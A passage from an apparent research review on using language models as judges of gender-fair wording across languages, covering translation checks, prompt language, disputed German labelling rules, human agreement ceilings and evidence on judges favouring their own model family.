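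The coherence result is doubtful, because the models rank in almost the same order in all three languages by the paper's own average scores. Those averages imply a tau of about 0.8 or higher for every pair of languages. The appendix also describes the Finnish and Hungarian rankings as stable, which contradicts the main text.

Rankings did change on another task, in which the judge had to work out a dialogue's settings from its text. GPT-4.1 mini came first in Estonian, Llama 3.3 70B in Finnish and Claude Sonnet 4 in Hungarian.

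Scores differed between languages even where the rankings were stable. All six models received lower grammar scores in Estonian than in Finnish or Hungarian. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, scored 3.17 in Estonian, 3.51 in Finnish and 3.57 in Hungarian. The models may write worse Estonian, or the judge may be stricter about it. The study can't establish which, because the texts differ and only the Estonian ones had human ratings. The same two explanations are possible when a chatbot's neutrality scores differ between languages.

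Human labels in every language would resolve the ambiguity, but researchers often do without them. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* started from 650 computational linguistics papers that mention model judges. A keyword search of titles and abstracts, followed by manual review, left 33 that used them in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, and eight reported no check. The only language checked is sometimes English, where a check is least needed. One team, for example, built a judge of dialogue coherence for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

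### Translation into English as a check

An easier check is to translate the texts into English and see whether the verdicts change. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) used it in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, a study of how models write to women and men. GPT-5 mini wrote pairs of persuasive messages that differed only in the recipient's gender, in English and 15 other languages. GPT-4o then compared the messages in each pair on 19 features, such as warmth and directness.

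Pauli and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the messages from the 15 languages into English and ran the judge again. The pattern across the 19 features hardly changed, with Spearman correlations between 0.90 and 0.99. The overall difference between messages to women and messages to men changed by less than 15% in 13 languages, but by 20% in Slovak and 52% in Vietnamese. A high correlation therefore does not rule out a large change in the size of an effect.

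The check works here because a warm message usually stays warm in translation. The verdicts also depended little on gendered words. When Pauli and colleagues replaced words such as "woman" and "man" in English messages with neutral ones, the new verdicts correlated at about 0.99 with the original verdicts.

A judge of gender-fair language has to label the wording that marks or avoids gender, and translation into English removes much of it. A good translator could render "die Lehrer", "die Lehrkräfte", "die Lehrerinnen und Lehrer" and "die Lehrer*innen" all as "the teachers". A judge that read only the English would have to give all four the same label. Translation can also add gender. Spanish "su trabajo" can mean his, her or their work, so a translator who picks "his" turns a neutral phrase into a masculine one.

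A better test keeps the original languages and uses sentences whose correct labels are already known. The professional translations in mGeNTE make this possible for Italian, Spanish and German. A judge that treats the languages alike should report similar neutral rates in all three. GPT-4o's rates of 8% and 49% show how clearly a judge can fail this test when the prompt is bad.

Researchers who make their own matched sentences should have speakers of each language check them, because a bad translation could make the judge look inconsistent. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that 10% to 14% of verdicts flipped in its language-switching test and recommends auditing the quality of the altered texts.

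### Which language should the instructions use?

English instructions are a reasonable default, although most of the evidence comes from tasks other than judging gendered wording. Liu and colleagues found that Jev's accuracy in checking answers, averaged over 22 languages, was 89.4% with English instructions and 89.2% with translated ones. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports better results with English instructions than with fully translated ones in tests that included Spanish and Basque. Chung and Freienthal found that translating the instructions into Estonian changed the scores by less than 0.05. In Piergentili's test, which did involve gendered wording, Italian instructions raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

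For some judges, the language of the instructions affects scores substantially. Mehrabi and colleagues had four open models score the same texts from 1 to 5, with instructions in English and in translation. On average, translating the instructions raised scores from Google's Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered those from Aya Expanse by 0.32. In Spanish, it raised Gemma's scores by 1.84 points and lowered those from Qwen 2.5 32B by 0.91. Poor translations may explain some of these differences, because native speakers checked the instructions in only some of the languages.

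Neither translated nor English instructions always produced scores closer to human ratings. On translations involving African languages, Gemma's correlation with human scores was 0.46 with translated instructions and 0.41 with English ones. For Aya Expanse, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.33. Researchers who prefer translated instructions should test them in every language with the judge they plan to use.

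English instructions still need examples in the language of the text, as in Piergentili and colleagues' prompts, because an English definition of "neutral" does not determine, for example, which Dutch job titles count as neutral.

### Languages with and without a test

Researchers have compared judges of neutral or inclusive wording with human raters in Italian, Spanish, German, Greek, Dutch and Polish. The evidence for French is narrower, because Doyen and Todirascu checked only whether their model could tell which nouns refer to people. Sitaram et al.'s misgendering study and the Arabic and Hindi results in *FairQE* are about referring to people by the right gender, so they do not show whether a judge recognises neutral wording.

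Anyone who wants to use a judge in Portuguese, Romanian or Czech should look for a test in that language and run one if none exists. A good result in a related language is not enough, because GPT-4o's results in Spanish and Italian were very different.

Even a perfect judge would not make neutrality scores fully comparable, because neutral writing is harder in some languages than in others. Finnish has no grammatical gender and uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a chatbot could score close to 100% there without any special wording. German and Spanish differ in the same way, but less. In "die müden Schüler" (the tired pupils), only the noun is masculine, whereas in "los alumnos cansados" all three words are. If one masculine word makes a sentence gendered, a chatbot has more chances to fail in Spanish.

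## Which wordings do judges and people label differently?

When the prompt states a clear rule, recent judges rarely mislabel paired forms or words such as "Lehrkraft". In German, most of their disagreements with people concern masculine nouns inside longer words, phrases that combine mismatched forms, and sentences that are only partly neutral. Some disagreements are mistakes by the judge. In others, the judge's label would be correct under a different guideline, which might be true of GPT-4o's labels for Dutch job titles.

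The most detailed evidence comes from *Reasoning About Gender* (Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues, 2026), a study of translation from Italian into the German of South Tyrol, an Italian region where public offices use both languages. The 272 Italian source sentences were adapted from administrative and legal texts, and each contained one word or phrase in a gender-fair form, such as "il lavoratore o la lavoratrice" (the worker, masculine or feminine) or "cittadinanza" (citizenry). Two DeepSeek models each translated every sentence, producing 544 German translations.

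One human evaluator labelled the translations, and so did two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The judges saw only the German. Human and judges had the same written guidelines, which follow Piergentili and colleagues in asking for the phrases about people first. There were four labels:

- *non-binary*, for neutral forms and inclusive signs: "Lehrkraft", "Lehrer*innen";
- *binary-gendered*, for paired forms, including shortened ones: "Lehrerinnen und Lehrer", "Lehrer/-in", "LehrerInnen";
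- *single-gendered*, for a masculine or feminine form alone: "Lehrer";
- *incoherent*, for forms that conflict within one phrase: "eine*n Journalist/in".

If the phrases in a sentence have different labels, the sentence gets the least inclusive one. The table shows how often each judge's label differed from the evaluator's.

| Evaluator's label | Sentences | GPT-4.1 errors | GPT-5.1 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
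| Incoherent | 24 | 91.3% | 78.2% |
| Single-gendered | 107 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Binary-gendered | 119 | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Non-binary | 294 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| All | 544 | 12.0% | 12.0% |

An error rate of 12% corresponds here to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.80 for each judge. Both judges did very well on paired forms, which the prompt defined and illustrated.

Incoherent sentences had the highest error rates, but they were rare. Single-gendered sentences produced more errors in total: 32 of GPT-4.1's 64 and 28 of GPT-5.1's 63, according to the paper's detailed breakdown. (Its text gives 65 errors.)

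Most of the errors made the translations look more inclusive than the evaluator found them. GPT-4.1 labelled 43 sentences non-binary that the evaluator had labelled otherwise, and missed only 8 that the evaluator had labelled non-binary. Overall, the evaluator labelled 54% of the translations non-binary, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1 and 59% for GPT-5.1.

### Two judges, mostly the same errors

Di Natale and colleagues report that only 9 of the 65 misclassified sentences differ between the judges. This most likely means that both judges misclassified about 56 of the same sentences, and each misclassified about nine others. The detailed breakdown supports this, because it allows at most 57 shared errors.

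If their errors were independent, two judges that each mislabel 65 of 544 sentences would both be wrong on about 8 of them (65 × 65 / 544). Accounting for some labels being harder than others raises the expected overlap to about 25, less than half the overlap the study found.

The shared errors could come from difficult wording, gaps in the instructions or mistakes by the evaluator. If the evaluator mislabelled a sentence that both judges labelled correctly, the study would count it as an error by both. Both judges also come from OpenAI, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes (see the next section).

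GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering and GPT-4.1 did not, but their overall error rates were the same. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

Reasoning seems to have helped with translation, however. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 found a non-binary wording for 75% of the chosen words, compared with 51% for V3, which did not reason. A model that reasons while translating can look for another phrasing, but reasoning is little help to a model acting as a judge if the prompt leaves out the rule it has to apply.

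Researchers sometimes run two judges and have a person check only the sentences that the judges label differently. Here, that person would have seen few of the errors.

### Masculine nouns inside longer words

Di Natale and colleagues treat a longer German word as single-gendered if it visibly contains a complete masculine noun. "Bürgerservice" (citizens' service) contains "Bürger" (citizen), and "Schülerschaft" (student body) contains "Schüler" (student). "Seniorenresidenz" (retirement home) also counts as single-gendered, but "Kundschaft" (clientele) doesn't, because German speakers no longer perceive it as gendered.

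Both DeepSeek models translated the Italian for "citizen service points" as "Bürgerservice", which the evaluator labelled single-gendered. Di Natale and colleagues attribute most of the judges' mistakes to compounds like this one.

But calling them mistakes depends on a disputed rule. The Umweltbundesamt (2021), Germany's environment agency, says "Bürgerservice" needs no gender-fair alternative because the focus is on the function, not a person. The Swiss Federal Chancellery tells officials to write "Kundendienst" (customer service) without adding a feminine form. Its list of gender-neutral collective nouns includes "Lehrerschaft" (teaching staff), which has the same structure as "Schülerschaft". But it acknowledges that some readers find such compounds unfair, and it prefers "Grundkurs" (basic course) to "Anfängerkurs" (beginners' course).

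The judges also had little chance of inferring the rule from the published prompt, which never mentions compounds. The prompt covers phrases that refer to people, which "Bürgerservice" arguably does not. It lists "die Bürgerschaft" (the citizenry) as non-binary, although the paper's analysis gives "Bürgerschaft" as an example of a noun that is often single-gendered. A judge that followed the prompt's example and labeled "Schülerschaft" non-binary would have been marked wrong.

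A "neutral" label for either word is therefore not a linguistic mistake. GPT-4.1 labelled 29 single-gendered sentences as non-binary, and GPT-5.1 labelled 25 that way. If all of these came from disputed words, accepting the judges' reading would cut their error rates to between 6% and 7%. The true reduction would be smaller, because some of the sentences probably contain ordinary masculine nouns. Accepting that reading would also turn correct labels into errors wherever a judge had labelled a sentence single-gendered only because of a compound.

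### "Man" and "wer"

The German pronoun "man" means "one" or "people in general", and "wer" means "who" or "whoever". Both are grammatically masculine, but neither has a feminine counterpart. Di Natale and colleagues count both as masculine, citing two German grammars, and acknowledge that guidelines differ on this.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery classifies "man", "wer", "jemand" (somebody) and "niemand" (nobody) as pronouns that show no gender. It recommends "wer" as a way to avoid masculine nouns, for example by writing "Wer ein Arzneimittel herstellt ..." (whoever manufactures a medicine) instead of using the masculine nouns for "the manufacturer, distributor or importer" of a medicine. Under Di Natale and colleagues' rule, that sentence would be single-gendered.

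The Swiss guide notes that in "Niemand kann sein Schicksal beeinflussen" (nobody can influence his fate), the word "sein" shows that "niemand" is grammatically masculine, which leads some readers to take the sentence to be about men. The guide suggests "das eigene Schicksal" (one's own fate) instead.

Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2024), in *Less than one percent of words would be affected by gender-inclusive language*, say that linguists disagree about whether such pronouns are inclusive. Labelling "man" neutral is therefore not a linguistic mistake either, but it does fail to follow the prompt, where a worked example marks "man" as masculine. The prompt has no such example for "wer", so a judge would have to infer that the same rule applies. Di Natale and colleagues do not report how many errors involved either pronoun.

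### An inclusive noun with the wrong article

R1 sometimes wrote "Die Kandidat:in" (the candidate). The colon signals all genders, but the singular article "die" is feminine. A consistent version would be "Der:die Kandidat:in". Under the guidelines, conflicting markers within a phrase make it incoherent, so a judge that labels "Die Kandidat:in" non-binary has made a linguistic mistake by accounting for the colon but not the article.

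GPT-4.1 labelled 14 incoherent sentences as non-binary, and GPT-5.1 labelled 12. GPT-5.1 made three fewer errors on incoherent sentences in total, which is too small a difference to show that it is better at checking agreement between words.

Some "incoherent" labels are weaker tests of the judge. "Der/die Mieter:in" (the tenant) counts as incoherent because the article uses a slash and the noun a colon. A publisher might want to correct that, but the phrase does not exclude women. Other sentences were labelled incoherent because the translator misread the Italian schwa and turned "professional" into "Beruf" (profession). A judge that sees only the German may be unable to detect this mistake.

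The German article "der" can also leave the gender open. In "die Einschaltung der Bürgerbeauftragten", the last two words can mean "of the ombudswoman" or "of the ombudspersons". Di Natale and colleagues list the phrase under single-gendered forms but note the ambiguity. The surrounding text might show which is meant, but a judge given only this sentence has to guess.

### Sentences that are only partly neutral

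A translation can neutralise one word and leave another gendered. When the DeepSeek models gave the chosen word a non-binary translation, about one sentence in seven still had gendered wording elsewhere. Under Di Natale and colleagues' rule, such a sentence is labelled by its gendered wording. A judge that misses a plain masculine noun such as "Lehrer" has made a linguistic mistake, but if it misses "man" or "Bürgerservice", the disagreement is about the rule.

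Researchers also differ in how they label a sentence that mixes neutral and gendered wording. Savoldi, Piergentili and colleagues (2024), in *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation*, gave these sentences a separate label, "partially neutral". One of their Italian examples neutralises "the rapporteur" as "chi ha redatto la relazione" (who wrote the report) but keeps the masculine "Commissario" (Commissioner).

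Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues (2025), in *Glitter*, avoided the problem by labelling one chosen noun in each German passage. One odd result is that they label "weibliche Verwandte" (female relatives) as neutral, because "Verwandte" alone shows no gender.

The same text can correctly receive three different labels under different rules. One worked example in Di Natale and colleagues' prompt begins "Man arbeitet mit Patient:innen" (one works with patients), and they label it single-gendered because of "man". Anyone who considers "man" masculine but uses Savoldi and colleagues' labels would call it partially neutral. Under the *Glitter* rules, it would be non-binary if "Patient:innen" were the chosen noun.

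Labelling a single noun should be easier, and GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.88 against human labels, averaged across labels and weighted by how common each one was. However, 77% of the nouns were masculine, so a judge that always answered "masculine" would have scored about 0.67. Two of the three open models that Pranav and colleagues tested did no better than that, and the third, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached only 0.72.

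### Is gender expressed at all?

In these German and Italian studies, the hard decision is often whether a text expresses gender at all. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) found the same when GPT-4o mini identified the gender of main characters in texts in English, Hindi, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. The model agreed with the two human annotators less than they agreed with each other (kappa 0.73), but the disagreements rarely came from confusing men with women.

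Both people named a specific gender for 71 of the 160 texts, and GPT-4o mini matched them on 69 of these (97.2%). The published agreement figures imply that on the other 89 texts, the model matched each person a little over 40% of the time on average. The two people agreed with each other on roughly 70% of those 89 texts.

GPT-4o mini and the annotators disagreed mostly about whether a text had a main character of identifiable gender. Kazemi and colleagues had the model first decide whether a text had a single main character and only then look for a gender, which may explain part of the disagreement. Macro F1 was 0.97 for texts with a single main character but 0.75 for the whole procedure. The English translations that the annotators read may also have contributed.

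The only task of a judge of gender-fair language is to decide whether wording is gendered or neutral. A high score for telling masculine from feminine wording is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise neutral wording.

### How far people agree

Trained annotators can agree closely on whether a sentence is neutral. Savoldi and colleagues had three native Italian speakers label translations by DeepL, Amazon Translate and GPT-4 as neutral, partially neutral or gendered. On the sentences that all three labelled, Fleiss' kappa was 0.89. All the disagreements were oversights, which the annotators then corrected. Piergentili used the study's labels to test the Italian classifier.

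That figure comes from favourable conditions. The annotators co-wrote the paper and revised their guidelines after a trial round. They received translations with the words that needed neutralising already marked. A third of the translations came from systems with no instruction to write neutrally, and about 97% of those were fully gendered, which made many of the decisions easy.

Other annotation projects report lower agreement, though on different tasks and measures. For *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, two annotators marked the masculine forms they would change in Polish texts. In the collection where they agreed least, the second annotator also marked 83.3% of the forms the first had marked. In Müller-Spitzer and colleagues' study of German press texts, the two annotators had an overall agreement of 77.89%. They had to decide, for instance,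 whether "die Wissenschaftler" (the scientists) meant a particular group of men or scientists in general. They read whole texts because a masculine form that looks generic in an excerpt may refer to specific men.

People agree much less about how acceptable a neutral translation is. Savoldi and colleagues' annotators also rated neutral translations on a four-point scale from acceptable to unacceptable. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of how closely raters' scores match, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Large gaps between scores lower it more than small ones.

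In one example, GPT-4 translated "journalists and human rights activists" into Italian as people working in journalism and people active in defending human rights. Two annotators found the repetition of "people" awkward, but one rated the translation somewhat acceptable and the other somewhat unacceptable. The third rated it unacceptable, partly because someone can work in journalism without being a journalist. Savoldi and colleagues kept such differences because they considered more than one answer valid.

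### The ceiling for a judge

The limit that human disagreement places on a perfect judge is easy to calculate if two labels are equally common and each annotator is right with probability a, with independent errors:

kappa between two annotators = (2a − 1)²

kappa between a perfect judge and one annotator = 2a − 1

The highest kappa the judge can be expected to reach is therefore the square root of the kappa between human annotators, or about 0.94 when the human kappa is 0.89. A similar rule applies to scores. With an intraclass correlation of 0.48, a perfect judge's expected correlation with one annotator is about 0.69.

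These ceilings are rough. They are higher if researchers combine the labels of several annotators, and a judge can exceed them by sharing the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. Still, a judge of Italian neutrality with a kappa of 0.80 probably has room to improve, while a correlation of 0.65 on acceptability could be close to the best possible.

Studies of other judging tasks also find that judges do better when more people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. The judge's score on a yes-or-no version of the task was 0.755 when only two of the five had chosen the winning label, and 0.80 when three or four had.

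A judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still miss fine distinctions that people can sometimes make. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined what chatbots do when a user disagrees with them, using four labels for what happened to the chatbot's original claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and a human expert and 0.54 between two humans, and the paper suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the distinctions themselves. But on the items where both humans chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. With only two labels, for keeping or dropping the claim, it matched them 85.2% of the time.

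Di Natale and colleagues' German labels come from only one evaluator, so nobody can run this check on them. A second evaluator, working without the first one's labels, could show which of the roughly 56 shared errors involve wordings that people label the same way. If both evaluators labelled "Die Kandidat:in" incoherent, that would be evidence against the judges' labels, while disagreement about "Bürgerservice" would be a reason to clarify the guideline.

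## Does the judge favour models from its own family?

In most studies that control for text quality, judges score text from their own model or its relatives somewhat higher than it deserves, often by a few percentage points. Almost none of this evidence concerns gendered wording, where mistakes that the judge shares with the evaluated model may be a bigger problem than favouritism.

Say a ministry asks GPT-4o how often a chatbot built on an OpenAI model writes gender-fair German. The chatbot's score could be too high for different reasons:

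- *Self-preference*: a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. This can happen only if the chatbot also runs on GPT-4o.
- *Family bias*: a judge scores outputs of related models higher than their quality warrants, for example those of an older or smaller GPT model.
- *Shared error*: two models make the same mistake. The chatbot writes "die Bürger" (the citizens, masculine) for people of any gender, and the judge labels it neutral.

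A judge can share an error with other models in its family without favouring them. If it classifies "die Bürger" as neutral, it will do so whoever wrote the phrase, and will overrate every model that uses such forms. Models from its own family gain an advantage only if they use these forms more often than their competitors do.

### How related models come to agree

Researchers don't normally tell a judge who wrote a text, so any favouritism has to come from the text itself. A judge may favour its own writing because it is familiar, since tokens that a model assigned high probability when writing are still probable when it reads them as a judge. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found judges overrate probable text. Related models learn from similar data and so tend to assign high probability to similar text, which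 could extend the effect to a whole family.

Common training data can also produce shared errors. If most Italian writers use "i cittadini" (the citizens, masculine) for everyone, a model may learn both to write it and to treat it as the ordinary form. This would affect every company's models, because they all learn from much the same public text. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested how systems translate job titles from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. All the systems, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2, favoured masculine forms. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several models consistently made feminine. The study didn't test the models as judges, but it gives little reason to expect any one family to be free of the masculine default.

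Developers can also pass on a model's habits directly, by training another model on its outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the model that wrote the training data is related to the judge. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. This gave each large model its own "students", and all three large models judged the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

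Their leakage score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with how often it wins when the other teacher is:

score = (wins under own teacher − average) / average

The average is a student's mean win rate across the two judges, and the published score is the mean of the two students' scores. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. Both judges compare the same answers, so a student does not score higher just by being better. The score does not show which judge is biased.

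For the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral, the score was 23.6%. It shrank as the link between the judge and the writer of the training data weakened:

| Link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student | 8.9% |
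| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. This may mean that neither was biased, but two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, because each would favour the other's student as much as its own.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of their teachers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%, but made almost no difference for the Llama and Gemini students.

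There are two reasons to expect less leakage when a judge labels gendered wording. First, a single translated sentence has little room for style or layout. Second, Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematical ones. Labelling a sentence under a written rule is more like answering such a question than scoring its "inclusiveness" from one to ten is.

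### Telling favouritism from quality

A judge that ranks its own answers first may be right, so testing for self-preference requires a measure of quality that does not come from that judge. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of a panel of three models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It defines self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

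One of their comparisons shows why the reference matters. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B each judged Qwen's answers against Llama's. The reference panel put Qwen's win rate at 54.5%, compared with 52.3% when Qwen judged and 50.0% when Llama judged. By the panel's standard, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 percentage points. Without the panel, the difference between the two judges would look like mild self-preference by Qwen.

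Self-preference was much stronger in small models. Qwen 2.5 0.5B overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, while Qwen 2.5 14B overrated its own by 2.1. Llama 3.1 8B overrated its own German-to-English translations by 2.5 points when compared with Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these tests, the translation test is the closest to judging translations for gender, although the judges were rating helpfulness.

A reference panel of language models is a risky choice for gendered wording. If the judge and every panel member treat "i cittadini" as neutral, the subtraction gives zero and the error goes undetected. Even on general helpfulness, the panel of Chen and colleagues matched human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

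Chen and colleagues also found that training two models on the same conversations made each favour its own answers less. Llama 3.1 8B's excess fell from 10.5 points to 2.1. The training probably works by making the models more alike, which may also lead them to share more mistakes.

### The regression in *Play Favorites*

Human scores are a better reference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used them in a regression, a formula fitted to the data that estimates the effect of several factors at once. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

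J = α + δ_j + β_j × H + γ_j × own + λ_F × family + η_d + ε

J is the score that judge j gives an answer, and H is the average human score for the same answer. The other terms are:

- α, a baseline common to all scores;
- δ_j, how lenient or strict judge j is in general;
- β_j, how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ones;
- γ_j, self-preference, which counts only when the judge wrote the answer ("own" is then 1, and otherwise 0);
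- λ_F, family bias, which counts only when a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer;
- η_d, an adjustment for the quality being scored, such as completeness or conciseness;
- ε, whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

In the paper's simplified example, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the remaining terms are zero. If humans give two answers 0.5 each, the judge scores another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The formula includes the human score, H, so a judge should not appear biased for scoring its own answers highly if they really are better. It also includes δ, so a judge that is generous to every model should not appear biased either.

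Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators also scored each answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human scores would predict. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

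The effects were small in absolute terms. The self-preference was comparable to a score difference of 0.02, and most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But a difference of that size mattered when Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The self-preference result calls for some caution because a regression tends to underestimate β when human scores are noisy, which can shift part of a strong model's real quality into γ. The human scores here were noisy by one measure (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28), though all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models, so this problem would make them look biased. However, noise does not easily explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet also raised the scores of the weaker Claude v2. The results were also similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human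 scores with those of judges from other families.

### Changing the judge while keeping the text

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a *crossed* design, in which every judge evaluates every model's answers. It covered four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. For each of 194 prompts, four judges, one from each family, compared the answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the study measures family bias rather than self-preference.

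The obvious calculation is to ask whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen's answers to everyone else's. It did, by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi. But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst, and this calculation mixes that difference with bias. Awuni and colleagues instead took one family's answers at a time and compared the judges:

| Answers by | Win rate under the family's own judge | Average win rate under the other three judges | Difference in points |
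|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Llama difference is due to rounding. Every family did better under its own judge, by 6.7 points on average (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Controlling for human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons left the effect unchanged, although the two annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48).

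The Llama result differs from the one in *Play Favorites*, which found no family bias for Llama. The two studies used different versions of Llama and different tasks, since one used scores and the other used choices between two answers. Llama had the smallest effect here too.

Awuni and colleagues then tested the familiarity explanation. They fed the judge the first 400 characters of each answer and recorded the probability it assigned to each token. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, so a typical token had a probability of about 50% in the first group and 25% in the second.

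After controls for quality, length and other factors, a same-family judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%. When Awuni and colleagues added token probability to the regression, that figure fell to about 12%, and the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. So a large part of family bias is associated with familiarity, but this does not prove that familiarity causes it. Good answers may be both easier to predict and more deserving of a win, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients for technical reasons. Awuni and colleagues suggest settling the question by varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

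A company's name is not always a good guide to which models are related. Koyama and colleagues had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions. After adjusting for how strictly each model judged and how well it wrote, they found that every model overrated its own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later LLaVA models, whose developers had reused parts of it or data from the LLaVA line. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues could not determine why, because companies do not publish their training data.

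### Two studies that seem to find no bias

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, report no self-preference when judges check short factual answers. They counted how often a model accepted its own answer while six other judges all rejected it. Among answers that did not exactly match the reference answer, this happened with 5.8% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and under 1% of those from a larger Llama and two Qwen models. They also found that preference for answers from "siblings" in the same family was weaker than preference for a model's own answers.

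They attribute this to the judge having the correct answer in front of it, which leaves little room for bias. That is convincing, and a clear rule about gendered wording might have some of the same effect. But their measure doesn't show how often Llama accepts other models' wrong answers, so the 5.8% may reflect leniency towards all models. It also leaves out every wrong answer that even one other judge accepted, so it misses errors that the judges share. When they allowed one of the six to agree with Llama, its figure rose to 12%.

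The second study, *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), uses much newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether chatbots responded acceptably to 500 prompts involving risks to children. The researchers compared the failure rates under each judge and saw no strong sign that judges favoured models from their own family.

However, their regression did show that judges favoured models from their own family. It covered 7,489 verdicts and controlled for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. The coefficient for a judge and a response from the same family was −0.35 (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), which means the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict were about 30% lower. A judge that would otherwise reject 30% of responses would reject about 23% of its own family's.

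*CAREBench* is therefore evidence of a modest bias, but it is better evidence of self-preference than of family bias. The regression includes responses only from the three judges plus Grok and Kimi, so every "same-family" response came from the judge itself. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effect did not substantially change how the models compared.

### What is known about gendered wording

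The most direct evidence comes from Hackenbuchner and colleagues, whose judge, GPT-4o, also produced some of the translations. It agreed less with the human labels on its own translations than on DeepL's in Greek, German and Spanish, though not in Dutch.

GPT-4o would produce this pattern if it made the same error when translating and judging. It used masculine forms more often than any other system, in about 77% of its Greek, German and Spanish translations, compared with 70% for DeepL. If it also mistook some of these forms for neutral ones when judging, it would disagree with the human raters most often on its own translations.

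But other explanations fit too. Agreement was lower still on translations by EuroLLM, which used masculine forms least often and is not a GPT model. The mix of labels also affects kappa. If there were only two labels, masculine and everything else, and raw agreement stayed at 90%, moving from DeepL's share of masculine forms to GPT-4o's would lower kappa by about 0.04. That could explain half of the Spanish gap (0.68 against 0.76), but only a small part of the much larger gaps in Greek and German.

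Most importantly, kappa does not show the direction of the errors. The same value could result from GPT-4o labelling masculine translations as neutral, which would make its own translations look fairer, or from labelling feminine ones as masculine, which would not. A table of human labels against judge labels for each system would show which errors GPT-4o made.

Piergentili and colleagues' test of GPT-4o on Italian translations by GPT-4 offers a second clue, although they did not design it to study family bias. GPT-4o missed a far larger share of the gendered sentences in these translations than in professional ones. Bias towards an older model from the same company could explain this, but so could the partly neutral sentences in GPT-4's output.

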